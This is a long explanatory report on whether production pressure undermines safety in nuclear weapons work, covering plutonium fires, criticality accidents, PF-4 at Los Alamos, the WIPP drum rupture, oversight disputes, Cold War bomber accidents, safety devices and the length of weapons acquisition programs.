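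In May 1969 plutonium ignited again, in another building. The fire spread along a connected line of gloveboxes, burning plastic windows and the combustible shielding that the plant had added to protect workers from radiation. The shielding also kept heat away from the detectors. The building had few sprinklers, because engineers feared that water could set off a nuclear chain reaction in the plutonium. Firefighters used water anyway and saved the roof. If the roof had failed, plutonium could have spread over the Denver suburbs.

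Demand for pits was high before both fires. In 1957 the plant was expanding to make a new kind of pit, and by 1969 it held large amounts of plutonium in crowded production lines. But the plant had twelve years between the fires to replace plastic windows and fit better detectors. Its managers either did not learn enough from the first fire or did not want to interrupt production for the changes. The 1969 fire also illustrates Perrow's point about safety devices, because the shielding that protected workers fed the fire.

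### The record of criticality accidents

All three plants are famous because of their accidents. A better test would be to count accidents of one kind at many plants over several decades. Such a count exists for criticality accidents.

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. When an atom of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If each fission causes k further fissions on average, one fission starts a chain with this expected total:

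total fissions = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the chain no longer dies out by itself. A worker pouring solution into a tank will probably notice nothing at either 0.9 or 0.99, so this is the kind of safety limit Rasmussen described, which people cannot see as they approach it. Above 1, a burst of radiation can kill someone standing beside the tank.

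McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, described 22 such accidents at plants that processed nuclear material. Nine people died, and three survivors lost limbs. A few of the plants made commercial fuel, and the count leaves out accidents during research experiments and with research reactors. By date and country, the 22 fall as follows:

| Decade | Soviet Union or Russia | United States | Britain | Japan | Total |
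|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1950s | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1960s | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 1970s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1980s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 22 |

Until Russian specialists shared their records in the 1990s, outsiders would have had no Soviet accidents to count, so any earlier comparison would have made the Soviet Union, the more secretive country, look safer.

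The 1940s are awkward for people who blame haste. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, was in an enormous hurry, and no plant had a criticality accident during the war. McLaughlin and colleagues think this was because plants handled so little material. Accidents became common only when the amount of material and the scale of the plants grew rapidly in the late 1950s, without a matching increase in attention to safety. (Two scientists at Los Alamos did die after criticality accidents in experiments, in 1945 and 1946.)

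Some accidents show how growing production could weaken safety. At Mayak in March 1953, the limit for each tank in one storage area was 500 grams of plutonium. The plant had recently added a second row of tanks because it was producing more solution than the first row could hold. To make room for new deliveries, workers planned to empty two tanks into a third, which would have put 624 grams in the third tank, over the limit. The log listed that tank as empty, but it held another 224 grams. These entries add up to 848 grams, close to the actual total of 842 that McLaughlin and colleagues give. The two tanks being emptied should never have held any solution. The operators had no training in criticality safety, and the building had no criticality alarm.

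In October 1965, engineers at Electrostal, a Soviet fuel plant, planned an extra filter because the plant was about to use more highly enriched uranium. The plant restarted production before staff could install it. Uranium oxide got through the existing filter system, which was missing a filter, and a chain reaction began twelve days after the restart. This is a fairly clear case of a plant forgoing a precaution to resume production.

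Strict limits can also create pressure to act quickly, as the fatal accident at Mayak in December 1968 illustrates. A shift supervisor found that a tank held more plutonium than the rules allowed and tried to correct this with improvised equipment, which the rules also prohibited. After a first chain reaction badly injured an operator, the supervisor tricked a radiation officer into leaving, went back into the room and set off another. The supervisor died about a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that in at least one fatal accident a supervisor had been too anxious to fix a problem before management found out, and they recommended encouraging staff to report mistakes instead of punishing them.

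### Why the accidents became rarer

Around 1960 the Soviet Union and the United States were each having about one criticality accident a year. After the mid-1960s the rate fell by about a factor of ten. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last American accident to 1978 and the last one anywhere to 1999.

Lower output could explain part of the American decline in accidents, because the United States began closing its plutonium reactors in 1964. It cannot easily explain the Soviet decline, because the Soviet Union kept most of its plutonium reactors running until 1987 or later. The Soviet Union had 11 accidents in the sixteen years from 1953 to 1968, but only one from 1969 to the end of 1987, compared with about 13 if the earlier rate had continued.

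Better knowledge is a more plausible explanation, especially where plants used it to design their equipment. A tall, narrow tank lets more neutrons escape than a wide tank of the same volume, and may lose so many that a chain reaction is impossible whatever the operator pours in. Before the first accident, nearly all Soviet process tanks had unsafe shapes because those shapes allowed more production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. The first collections of data on safe quantities appeared in the late 1950s, and managers began to employ specialists in criticality safety.

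Stricter rules probably helped too, and the first national standards date from the mid-1960s. But the plants already had rules, and workers broke them before several accidents. At Mayak in December 1965, an operator loaded a tank with about seven times the permitted uranium because of a clerical mix-up between batches 1726 and 1826. The same mistake would have been harmless in a narrow enough tank. The plant replaced most of its process equipment over the next two or three years.

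Even managers who care only about production now also have a strong reason to prevent criticality accidents. Mayak was back to normal operation within several days of the 1965 accident, but since the mid-1970s, according to ANS, criticality accidents have tended to close plants for very long periods, sometimes permanently.

The plants made several changes at about the same time, and nobody has measured how much each one contributed. Still, the Soviet record suggests that a plant can become much safer without cutting output sharply. The safer tanks were more expensive and less convenient for production, so managers had to give up some speed to get them.

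### The pause at PF-4

The United States tried a much more drastic remedy at PF-4, the plutonium building at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. PF-4 opened in 1978, and after Rocky Flats closed it was the only place in the country that could make pits.

In August 2011 technicians in PF-4, the plutonium building at Los Alamos National Laboratory, put several plutonium rods close together to photograph them, which could have started a chain reaction. Many of the laboratory's criticality specialists left afterward. By 2013 violations of the criticality rules were rising. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to advise the Energy Department, had found that the laboratory was ignoring national standards and sometimes had no proper safety analysis for its work. In June 2013 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused most of the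 work in PF-4. The board had no power to close the building, so the decision depended on McMillan, who was also responsible for production.

The laboratory restarted less dangerous work first and took about three years to resume most of the rest. According to an internal estimate that the Center for Public Integrity published in 2017, the pause cost as much as $1.36 million a day in lost productivity. Three years at that rate would total about $1.5 billion, but the actual loss must have been lower because work resumed in stages. The laboratory made no pits for the stockpile during the pause.

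The pause gave the laboratory time to hire and train specialists, redo safety analyses and rewrite procedures that workers had been unable to follow. This work was still incomplete in early 2017, when the Energy Department reviewed criticality safety at 24 of its sites and found that only Los Alamos did not meet expectations. The laboratory used part of the pause to rebuild a team it could have kept, so earlier neglect caused some of the delay.

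No one can say whether the pause prevented an accident. No American plant had had a criticality accident since 1978, so three more years without one at a single building are weak evidence that it did. The better argument for stopping is that nobody at the laboratory could then show that the work was safe, and a SUBSAFE auditor would have stopped a submarine for the same reason.

### A deadline for removing waste

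While PF-4 was idle, another part of the laboratory was hurrying to ship out thousands of waste drums stored above ground. A wildfire had come within a few kilometers of the drums in 2011, and New Mexico wanted them removed. The laboratory agreed to send them by June 30, 2014 to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in the same state, in a salt bed about 650 meters underground.

Some of the drums contained nitrate salts, which can make other materials burn fiercely. Packers had to mix the salts with an absorbent, and a mineral such as clay would have been safe. But the laboratory contractor's revised packing instructions, issued in 2012, called for an organic absorbent instead of an inorganic one, and the packers used wheat-based cat litter. On February 14, 2014, one of these drums overheated and burst underground. At least 21 workers took in small amounts of radioactive material,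 and a little escaped at the surface.

Energy Department investigators concluded that the accident was preventable. Packers followed the wrong instructions for more than a year, filling hundreds of drums. A chemist could have spotted the danger in minutes, so a thorough check of the new instructions would have caused almost no delay. The deadline probably made people less likely to question the instructions, but the laboratory also had no reliable way to ensure that the right person read the change.

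The deadline was itself a safety measure, meant to get the drums moved before a wildfire could reach them. Officials halted the shipments after the rupture, and the laboratory missed the deadline. WIPP received no new waste for more than three years, so drums across the country stayed above ground longer. The recovery cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Problems at WIPP continue, with two near misses in August 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026).

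### Old buildings and late upgrades

Delaying a safety improvement can also be dangerous. The board has wanted a better ventilation system for PF-4 for more than 20 years, according to *LANL Reneges on Active Confinement Ventilation Systems at PF-4*, a campaign group's text. The system would keep the air pressure inside lower than outside during an earthquake or fire, so that air would leak in instead of carrying plutonium out. The laboratory at first agreed to install it, but the campaigners accuse it of breaking that commitment.

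Suppose an earthquake strong enough to cause a serious release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If the upgrade is delayed for 20 years, the chance of at least one such earthquake in that time is about 2 percent. Postponing the upgrade by one year adds only a tenth of a percentage point, so each postponement is easy to defend. The possible harm is also uncertain. KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026) covers new research that found an accident at Los Alamos could kill more people than the government had estimated.

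Other improvements have been slow too. In February 2026 federal officials approved safety documents for PF-4 that met a 2014 standard, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 20, 2026* (2026). That June a crew went to replace valves on the building's fire-water supply but lacked some of the right fittings. They replaced one valve, and the laboratory postponed the rest until the end of the year. The same week staff confirmed that nuclear material had been in non-standard containers, outside any glovebox, for several years.

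New buildings would solve some of these problems, but they are late. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that the combined delays on major construction projects at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons plants, grew from 9 years to 30 between two assessments. It attributes them to management, suppliers and the cost of materials. None of these delays improved safety, and some keep people working in old buildings for longer.

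### The case for making pits faster

NNSA now wants PF-4 to produce pits much faster. In February 2026 its deputy administrator for defense programs, David Beck, sent officials a list of goals he thought they could achieve by the end of 2028. One was to make PF-4 capable of producing 100 pits a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. Beck told senators in May that the number of pits made at Los Alamos would triple by the end of the year.

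Beck's main reason was military. In the memo, quoted in the Albuquerque Journal (2026), he wrote that "our adversaries are advancing their capabilities in key nuclear domains." He thought this was eroding America's advantage and that the country had to "urgently accelerate" the modernization of its weapons and plants. NNSA also wants to be able to replace pits if their plutonium deteriorates.

Critics doubt that the need for new pits is urgent. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, cite three studies by JASON, a scientific group that advises the government. In 2006 JASON found that most pits would last at least 100 years, and those in today's stockpile are roughly 37 to 48 years old. In 2019 it urged the government to restore pit production "as expeditiously as possible", which supports NNSA's position. In its latest study JASON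 still recommends restoring production, but Spaulding and Asplund note that it does so with less urgency and finds no imminent risk from aging.

In the model of the trade-off between risk and delay, this disagreement is about d, the loss from waiting another year. If Beck is right about America's rivals, d is large and some extra risk in the plant may be worth accepting. But d is small if aging is the only concern and the pits will last another fifty years, in which case there is time to fix the building first.

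The plan may also be too optimistic. In April 2026 NNSA still had no full cost estimate for pit production that met GAO's standards, and GAO has also criticized the agency for waiting to draw up an integrated master schedule. A production target that nobody has checked against the available staff and equipment can create schedule pressure even if work proceeds at a normal speed.

### Round-the-clock work and glovebox fires

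PF-4 began operating around the clock, seven days a week, in April 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *TA-55 24/7 shift information* explains that staff must make pits while replacing the building's equipment, and that the new equipment should make production more reliable. Some of the extra shifts therefore go to replacing equipment, which could also make the building safer.

Night work has had problems. In April 2026, a bag of waste from removed equipment broke open during a night shift and spread contamination along a corridor. A year earlier, the board's inspectors watched a day shift deal with a water leak. In DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 21, 2025* (2025), they judged that it had responded better than a recent night shift because more specialists were available to help. This impression rests on two incidents, but it suggests that longer hours are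 riskier when support staff do not work them too.

DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) describes a fire on June 15, 2026 in a furnace inside a PF-4 glovebox. Workers were heating a resin designed to recover americium, a radioactive metal, but had not loaded any americium onto it. They left the furnace running unattended, which their permit allowed, and returned to find smoke and flames. They switched it off and raised the alarm, and the fire went out by itself. Nobody was hurt and no contamination spread. Inspectors did not yet know why the resin had ignited, because the planned temperature should have been too low to ignite it.

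A week later DNFSB inspectors counted this as the fourth preventable glovebox fire since the start of 2023. Most of PF-4's gloveboxes have no automatic fire suppression, although the Energy Department's standards call for it and Rocky Flats showed how dangerous a glovebox fire can be. In about 2017 managers decided to rely instead on detailed fire evaluations of each operation, which work only if someone repeats them whenever the work changes. Before three of the four fires, staff had changed the work in ways that added fire hazards, and no specialist had evaluated those hazards.

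The dates give little support to the idea that the latest acceleration caused the fires. Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) lists the other three, in January 2023, November 2023 and March 2025, all before the move to seven-day operation and Beck's memo. There were three fires in 27 months before the change and one in the 15 months after it. Four fires are too few to show a trend, and the laboratory was already expanding pit work in 2023, so production pressure may still have played a part.

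Managers are also trying to cut paperwork. Mark Davis, a deputy director of the laboratory, reported in June that this had given PF-4 more time for production, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Davis highlights productivity gains at PF-4 through reduced administrative burdens* (2026). The effect on safety depends on which paperwork they cut. Critics of slow programs would expect managers to be able to save time without adding risk, and dropping a redundant signature may do that. But a fire evaluation is also paperwork, and the lack of one contributed to the severity of several fires.

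Workers' experience may matter as much as their hours. Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who opposes the new pits, warns in the group's *New Plutonium Pits for Nuclear Weapons Are Not Needed* that inexperienced staff will be using new equipment and procedures under time pressure. An organization with few experienced people might be wise to raise output slowly even if every pit were urgently needed.

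### The safety board loses members and access

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is independent of the Energy Department, but it is not a full safety authority because it cannot stop or refuse work. It makes recommendations, and the department must respond to them publicly. The department can still go a long time without acting on a recommendation, as it did with PF-4's ventilation.

The board is now much weaker. It should have five members, but by July 2026 it had only one, Patricia Lee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). On March 10, the Energy Department's leaders issued a memo on how staff should deal with the board. Officials in Nevada cited the memo when they refused to give the board information, according to inspectors in DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). *Here's why a top safety watchdog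 can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the department has withheld unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases.

On July 10 the board told Congress that these were the worst problems with access in its history. It was especially concerned because production was rising while the department was changing its safety rules. The department titled its memo as a clarification of existing arrangements. It had not answered the board's complaint when ExchangeMonitor published *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

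Critics link the dispute to a department initiative called Project Velocity. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), an Arms Control Association briefing whose speakers included a former chair of the board, argues that the initiative is meant to weaken safety rules and oversight so that the plants can produce more. It points out that secrecy during the Cold War allowed the plants to harm workers and people living nearby. The department could reply that the board has never run a plant and that answering its requests takes up staff time. That might justify fewer requests, but it is a weaker reason for withholding a schedule of hazardous work from the board that oversees it.

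The board has also suspended many of its public reports, including the weekly reports in which its inspectors described the glovebox fires. In October 2026, a laboratory caught fire at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where NNSA is building a second pit plant. Officials told the public they had found no contamination outside the laboratory, according to *Fire at South Carolina nuclear site triggers emergency but no contamination found* (Tucker and Winkie, 2026). If reports of small fires at Los Alamos become less frequent after the summer of 2026, outsiders will have trouble telling whether there were fewer fires.

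## Nuclear weapons in service: alert flights and late safety devices

Once a nuclear weapon leaves the plant, its handlers are under pressure to keep it ready for use at short notice. During the Cold War the US Air Force wanted bombers that could attack within minutes of a warning, so crews loaded, moved and flew real nuclear weapons in peacetime. Some of those weapons fell, burned or crashed, but none produced a nuclear explosion.

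### Thirty-two accidents

The official record is the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*. It describes 32 accidents, including cases in which a weapon burned, its ordinary explosive went off, radioactive material leaked or somebody lost a weapon. By period and activity, they fall as follows:

| Activity | 1950 | 1956–59 | 1960–68 | 1980 | Total |
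|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving weapons to another base | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Airborne alert | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Alert drills on the ground | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Other aircraft accidents | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Missiles at launch sites | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Storage, and one classified accident at sea | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 14 | 12 | 1 | 32 |

Aircraft were involved in 27 of the 32 accidents. None appear for 1951 to 1955 or for 1969 to 1979. Poor records may explain the earlier gap, because the armed services had different reporting rules at the time.

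The true number is probably higher. Maggelet and Oskins (2014) note in *How Many Broken Arrows?* that the official count rose from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and then to 32, and that it still omits four failed Thor missile launches in 1962. According to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, a study in the 1970s found that at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968.

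Safety rules contributed to some accidents. In 1957 a bomb fell out of a B-36 near Albuquerque while the crew was removing a locking pin. The rules required crews to remove the pin during landing so that they could drop the bomb in an emergency. The next year a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb on Mars Bluff, South Carolina, where its conventional explosive wrecked a house and injured six people. The Air Force then told crews to lock bombs in place. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) points out that this made accidental drops less likely but crashes more dangerous.

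### Bombers in the air around the clock

Crews kept a capsule of nuclear material outside early nuclear bombs and inserted it only when they needed the weapon. This step was slow, but it made the bombs safer. In all ten listed accidents up to the end of 1957, the capsule was absent or outside the bomb, so a nuclear explosion was impossible.

Designers then introduced sealed-pit weapons, which kept their nuclear material inside permanently and were ready for immediate use. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reproduces a 1958 debate among officials. Lewis Strauss, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a crash could now scatter plutonium and force an evacuation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor".

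The Air Force began carrying these weapons on airborne alert, a program that kept armed B-52s flying day and night so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. Kristensen's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* dates the first flights to 1958 and reports that up to 12 armed bombers were in the air at any time.

Twelve bombers kept in the air around the clock fly about 105,000 hours a year. If one crashes every 300,000 hours, the program will have a crash roughly every three years, even with excellent crews and maintenance. A bomber waiting on a runway adds no flying hours. Alert missions also needed repeated midair refueling, which brought two large aircraft within meters of each other.

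On January 24, 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. Its two hydrogen bombs fell out, and the breakup started the arming sequence in both. One came down by parachute almost undamaged, and a single switch, still set to "safe", kept it from exploding. The impact turned the other bomb's switch to "armed" but broke the contacts inside it. The same type of switch had failed in other incidents. During the breakup, cords had pulled out the bombs' safety pins. The National Security Archive notes that engineers had already begun removing such cords before the accident.

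On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its refueling plane above Palomares, Spain, killing seven of the eleven people aboard the two aircraft. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four nuclear bombs went off on the ground and scattered plutonium. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and plants. It took until April to recover one bomb from the sea.

Two years later, on January 21, 1968, fire broke out aboard a B-52 that was monitoring the early warning radar at Thule, Greenland. The plane crashed on the sea ice, killing one crew member, and its four bombs burned. The next day the Air Force ordered crews to take the weapons off the alert flights.

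The Department of Defense gave three reasons for ending the program: the accidents, the cost, and new long-range missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. With these missiles, the country lost much less by grounding the bombers. The Air Force had kept the bombers flying after the Goldsboro accident, when it had fewer such missiles.

Ending the flights explains only part of the later improvement. Historians often link two more B-52 crashes, in 1961 and 1964, to airborne alert. Excluding those two and the three described above leaves seven accidents from 1960 to 1968. At that rate, about nine more would be expected by the end of 1980, but only one occurred. The chance of one or fewer at that rate is about 1 in 1,100.

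Safer transport may have helped. In the 1970s government analysts found that crashes during takeoff and landing were the main danger when the Energy Department's predecessor shipped weapons by air. The agency stopped those flights and moved its weapons in specially built trucks (Stevens 2001, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*), a precaution that caused little delay.

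### Safer designs and old weapons

In 1968 the Pentagon official Carl Walske set numerical safety standards for warheads. In normal conditions, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion was to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident it was to be no more than one in a million. Designers worked on three kinds of protection:

- **One-point safety.** The ordinary explosive in a nuclear weapon must go off in a precise way to cause a nuclear explosion. In a one-point-safe weapon, an explosion that starts at any single point has at most a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT.
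- **An isolated firing circuit.** A barrier shields the essential electrical parts from stray power. Two devices called strong links block the way in until one receives a deliberate signal from the operator and the other detects the motion of a real flight. A weak link fails early in a fire and disables the weapon.
- **Insensitive explosive.** This is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire. It has only about two thirds as much energy per pound as the usual kind, so the weapon has to be heavier or less powerful.

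Engineers estimated that each strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the links fail independently, both will fail in fewer than one in a million accidents. But if one accident in 100,000 causes both to fail at once, the risk is about 11 in a million, and better links would barely reduce it.

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, developed the isolated circuit in 1972. The first weapon with the circuit entered service in 1977, and the first with insensitive explosive in 1979. By early 1990, 52 percent of American weapons had the isolated circuit and 25 percent had insensitive explosive, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). Nearly half the stockpile still did not meet the standards Walske had set more than twenty years earlier.

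### Sixteen years of warnings

Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013) made the Sandia engineers' campaign for safer weapons widely known. Bob Peurifoy, one of the campaign's leaders, concluded in 1973 that the older bombs carried by aircraft were too dangerous to keep on alert without changes. Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for decades, describes what followed.

Sandia's own senior managers were the first to reject a plan to modify the older bombs, in February 1974. Some argued that the changes would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would soon replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. That November Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the government anyway, recommending retiring or modifying seven types of weapon over ten years and replacing four others.

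In Stevens's view, officials mostly stalled by asking for detailed safety studies. Stevens led work on the new safety design and is therefore a partisan witness. It was reasonable to study the problem before paying to modify thousands of weapons, but the main studies were finished by the late 1970s. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, and a presidential task group later found it "distressing" that modifications had not begun until 1984.

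The short-range missile SRAM-A stayed on alert longest. Bombers carried it while parked near runways with their crews ready to take off. Safety engineers, who had raised concerns since 1974, feared an engine fire or a collision with another plane. By 1990 Sandia had given its safety briefings to some 5,000 people. A senator who heard one in 1989 promised to raise the matter with the energy secretary. In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported that the missile was still on alert, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed it from the alert bombers that June.

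### The Drell panel

Congress asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the whole stockpile. In their December 1990 report for the House Armed Services Committee, they found no technical reason for the delay in modifying older weapons. They blamed the delay on the military's preference for light, powerful warheads and long-range missiles, and on budgets that put new weapons ahead of improvements to old ones. Officials had also kept unsafe weapons in service because they expected replacements.

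Some of the delay was harder to avoid, because computers had only become powerful enough to model accidents realistically in three dimensions in the previous three years. These simulations showed that some warheads were more likely to explode accidentally than engineers had thought. The government quickly modified nuclear artillery shells in response, which is evidence that it could act fast when it accepted that a danger was serious.

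In 1983 officials chose the more sensitive explosive for the W88, the new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile, so that the missile could carry eight warheads to its full range. They judged that insensitive explosive would add little safety, because the Navy handled these missiles in isolated places. The panel calculated that insensitive explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads, losing perhaps 10 percent of the range, or making each warhead somewhat less powerful. It suggested that the government consider a redesign while Rocky Flats was shut and could not make more pits, but the Navy kept the original design.

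The panel also wanted people outside the design teams to look for dangers in each weapon and to be able to take disputes to the most senior officials. Existing safety groups had a conflict of interest, because the service that would use the weapon chaired them and most members reported to it. The panel argued that in any dispute, officials should have to prove the weapon safe.

Cheney made the removal of SRAM-A from alert permanent that December, and in 1991 the two departments issued a joint safety policy. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's paper, also called *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, most of the panel's concerns had been resolved by the mid-1990s, largely because the government had retired the weapons involved. The end of the Cold War probably did more to remove unsafe weapons than the modification program did. Stevens complains that a safety committee created in 1989 was no longer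 a separate body by mid-1994.

### Sagan's test of the two theories

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compares Perrow's pessimistic normal accident theory with the more optimistic high reliability theory. Sagan chose the American nuclear force as a hard test for Perrow's theory because the force had strict discipline, many backups and no accidental war. He searched its records, especially from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for close calls that high reliability theorists would not expect.

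Sagan found many safety problems. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to signal nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In Montana, crews hurried the first Minuteman missiles into service using makeshift arrangements that weakened the safeguards against unauthorized launch. Sagan also argued that the bomber above Thule, meant to help confirm whether an attack had taken place, could have caused a false alarm if its weapons had exploded near the radar.

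Sagan sided with Perrow because backups had created new dangers and because units had hidden mistakes or explained them away, so commanders had learned less than the optimists would predict.

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He said the Berkeley group had described how some organizations achieved unusually good records, and had not promised that others could eliminate accidents by copying them. Sagan's account of the group's view was more careful than La Porte's reply suggests. In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan wrote that they had no "naive belief" in perfect human rationality.

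The close calls support both readings. The Wisconsin alarm shows how a safety system can create danger, but someone noticed the mistake and stopped the planes, as high reliability theory would predict. Sagan looked for failures and had no count of the alarms and exercises that went well, so his cases show that serious errors happened but not how often.

Leveson and colleagues think the two schools failed to address each other's arguments partly because they confused reliability with safety. A bomb is reliable if it explodes when someone orders it to, and safe if it never explodes otherwise. Airborne alert made a retaliatory strike more reliable and accidents more likely.

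### What no accidental detonation can prove

Ray Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called the nuclear safety record "perfect" after 45 years. The record shows that crashes and fires do not commonly cause nuclear explosions. But in sixteen of the 32 listed accidents, the nuclear material was missing, separate or in pieces. Because none of the other sixteen caused a nuclear explosion, the upper bound on the chance of one is about 17 percent per accident. Confirming Walske's standard of one in a million from experience alone would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

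A clean record is also likely even if some weapons are very unsafe. Suppose five accidents each leave a bomb with one working switch, as at Goldsboro, and such a switch fails one time in twenty. The chance that none of the five bombs explodes is still 77 percent.

*Origens dos acidentes*, a Brazilian university's summary of Sagan's argument, notes that only a few countries had held nuclear weapons, and for only about fifty years, so any estimate of the danger should include near misses. Near misses can reveal which protections failed, but they do not give a probability. The Drell panel thought it physically impossible to confirm odds of one in a million for every kind of accident. It wanted engineers to test components, look for overlooked dangers and remove the largest risks they could find.

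## Weapons acquisition: do longer programs deliver safer weapons?

Troops use most other weapons far more often than nuclear bombs, so accidents are common enough to measure as a rate per flight hour. Researchers have measured how long more than 200 American weapons programs took, but they have seldom compared program length with accident rates. Most of the evidence on whether slower programs produce safer weapons therefore comes from individual cases.

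### From requirement to service

In the traditional American process, a military service writes down what a new weapon must do, and senior officers approve the requirement. Officials compare possible solutions and pay for early work on the technology. At a decision called Milestone B, they formally start the program, and full-scale engineering begins. At Milestone C, they approve production at a low rate. Ordinary troops then try the weapon in realistic conditions, a stage called operational testing. Once the first units can use and maintain the weapon, the service declares "initial operational capability". Full-rate production usually follows.

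The length of this process depends on when one starts counting. In *Assessing Weapon System Acquisition Cycle Times*, Van Atta, Kneece and colleagues (2015) found no official definition of cycle time. Most of the six programs they examined addressed needs that the services first stated between 2004 and 2010, and most were expected to enter service in 2020 or later. Counting only from Milestone B would leave out several of those years.

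*Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020) measured how long programs took from their formal start to initial capability. Dwyer, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found an average of 6.9 years for programs begun since the early 1960s. Among completed programs, this duration showed no trend over time, which agrees with Tate's results.

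GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, gives a much higher average of just over 12 years. Programs already in service had taken about 11 years, and those still in development were expected to take more than 12. Six programs had no new delivery date, so the average will probably rise.

Part of the gap between 7 and 12 years comes from how programs are counted. Dwyer treated upgrades and variants as separate programs, and these tend to be quick. GAO looks at the programs under way in a given year, which include a disproportionate number of long ones because they stay under way for more years. Suppose the Pentagon starts equal numbers of 5-year and 15-year programs each year. The average new program takes 10 years, but a snapshot of the programs under way contains three times as many long ones as short ones, so the average in the snapshot is 12.5 years. Counting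 differences cannot explain the whole gap, because GAO's own average was lower in 2019, at about 10 years. Tate found that cycle times were rising for the most expensive programs, which could account for some of the increase.

### Where the time goes

RAND's *Prolonged Cycle Times and Schedule Growth in Defense Acquisition* reviews the many explanations for slow programs offered since the 1960s. The studies by Van Atta, Dwyer and Tate give more weight to difficult technology and unrealistic plans than to paperwork.

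Van Atta and colleagues found that process delays, such as contract disputes and rewritten strategies, usually added months rather than years to a program. This seems to conflict with GAO's 2015 finding that programs spent over two years on the documents for one milestone, but both can be true if engineers keep working while other people write the documents. Van Atta and colleagues also found little evidence that the services gave up requirements to get a weapon sooner.

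Dwyer found that programs entered service about 16 months sooner, on average, if they began when the defense secretary's office supervised the military services closely. Close supervision may stop a service from promising too much at the start. But this result compares whole eras, which also differed in technology and in what the services wanted to buy. It is therefore weak evidence that oversight speeds programs up, though it is better evidence that oversight is not the main cause of delays.

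Software development may set a minimum length for many weapons programs. Tate used a standard estimating tool to predict how long software projects of different sizes should take, then compared recent weapons programs with those predictions. Almost all the programs took at least as long as predicted. If this is a real limit, removing reviews will not get a software-heavy aircraft into service sooner, and a manager who promises an earlier date will mainly create schedule pressure.

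Satellites took longer than other systems in Dwyer's data. She said this was partly because engineers can upgrade an aircraft in service but can do little to a satellite after launch, so they have to get its design right first. This is one of the few cases in the research where extra time clearly reflects caution.

### The missing link to accidents

All these studies measure cost, schedule and performance. They seldom record whether the finished weapon later killed the people using it.

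The only direct evidence in these studies linking schedules to failures is Bearden's work on space probes, which Tate cites. The Goddard analysts could not reproduce its result for development time, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about tanks and aircraft.

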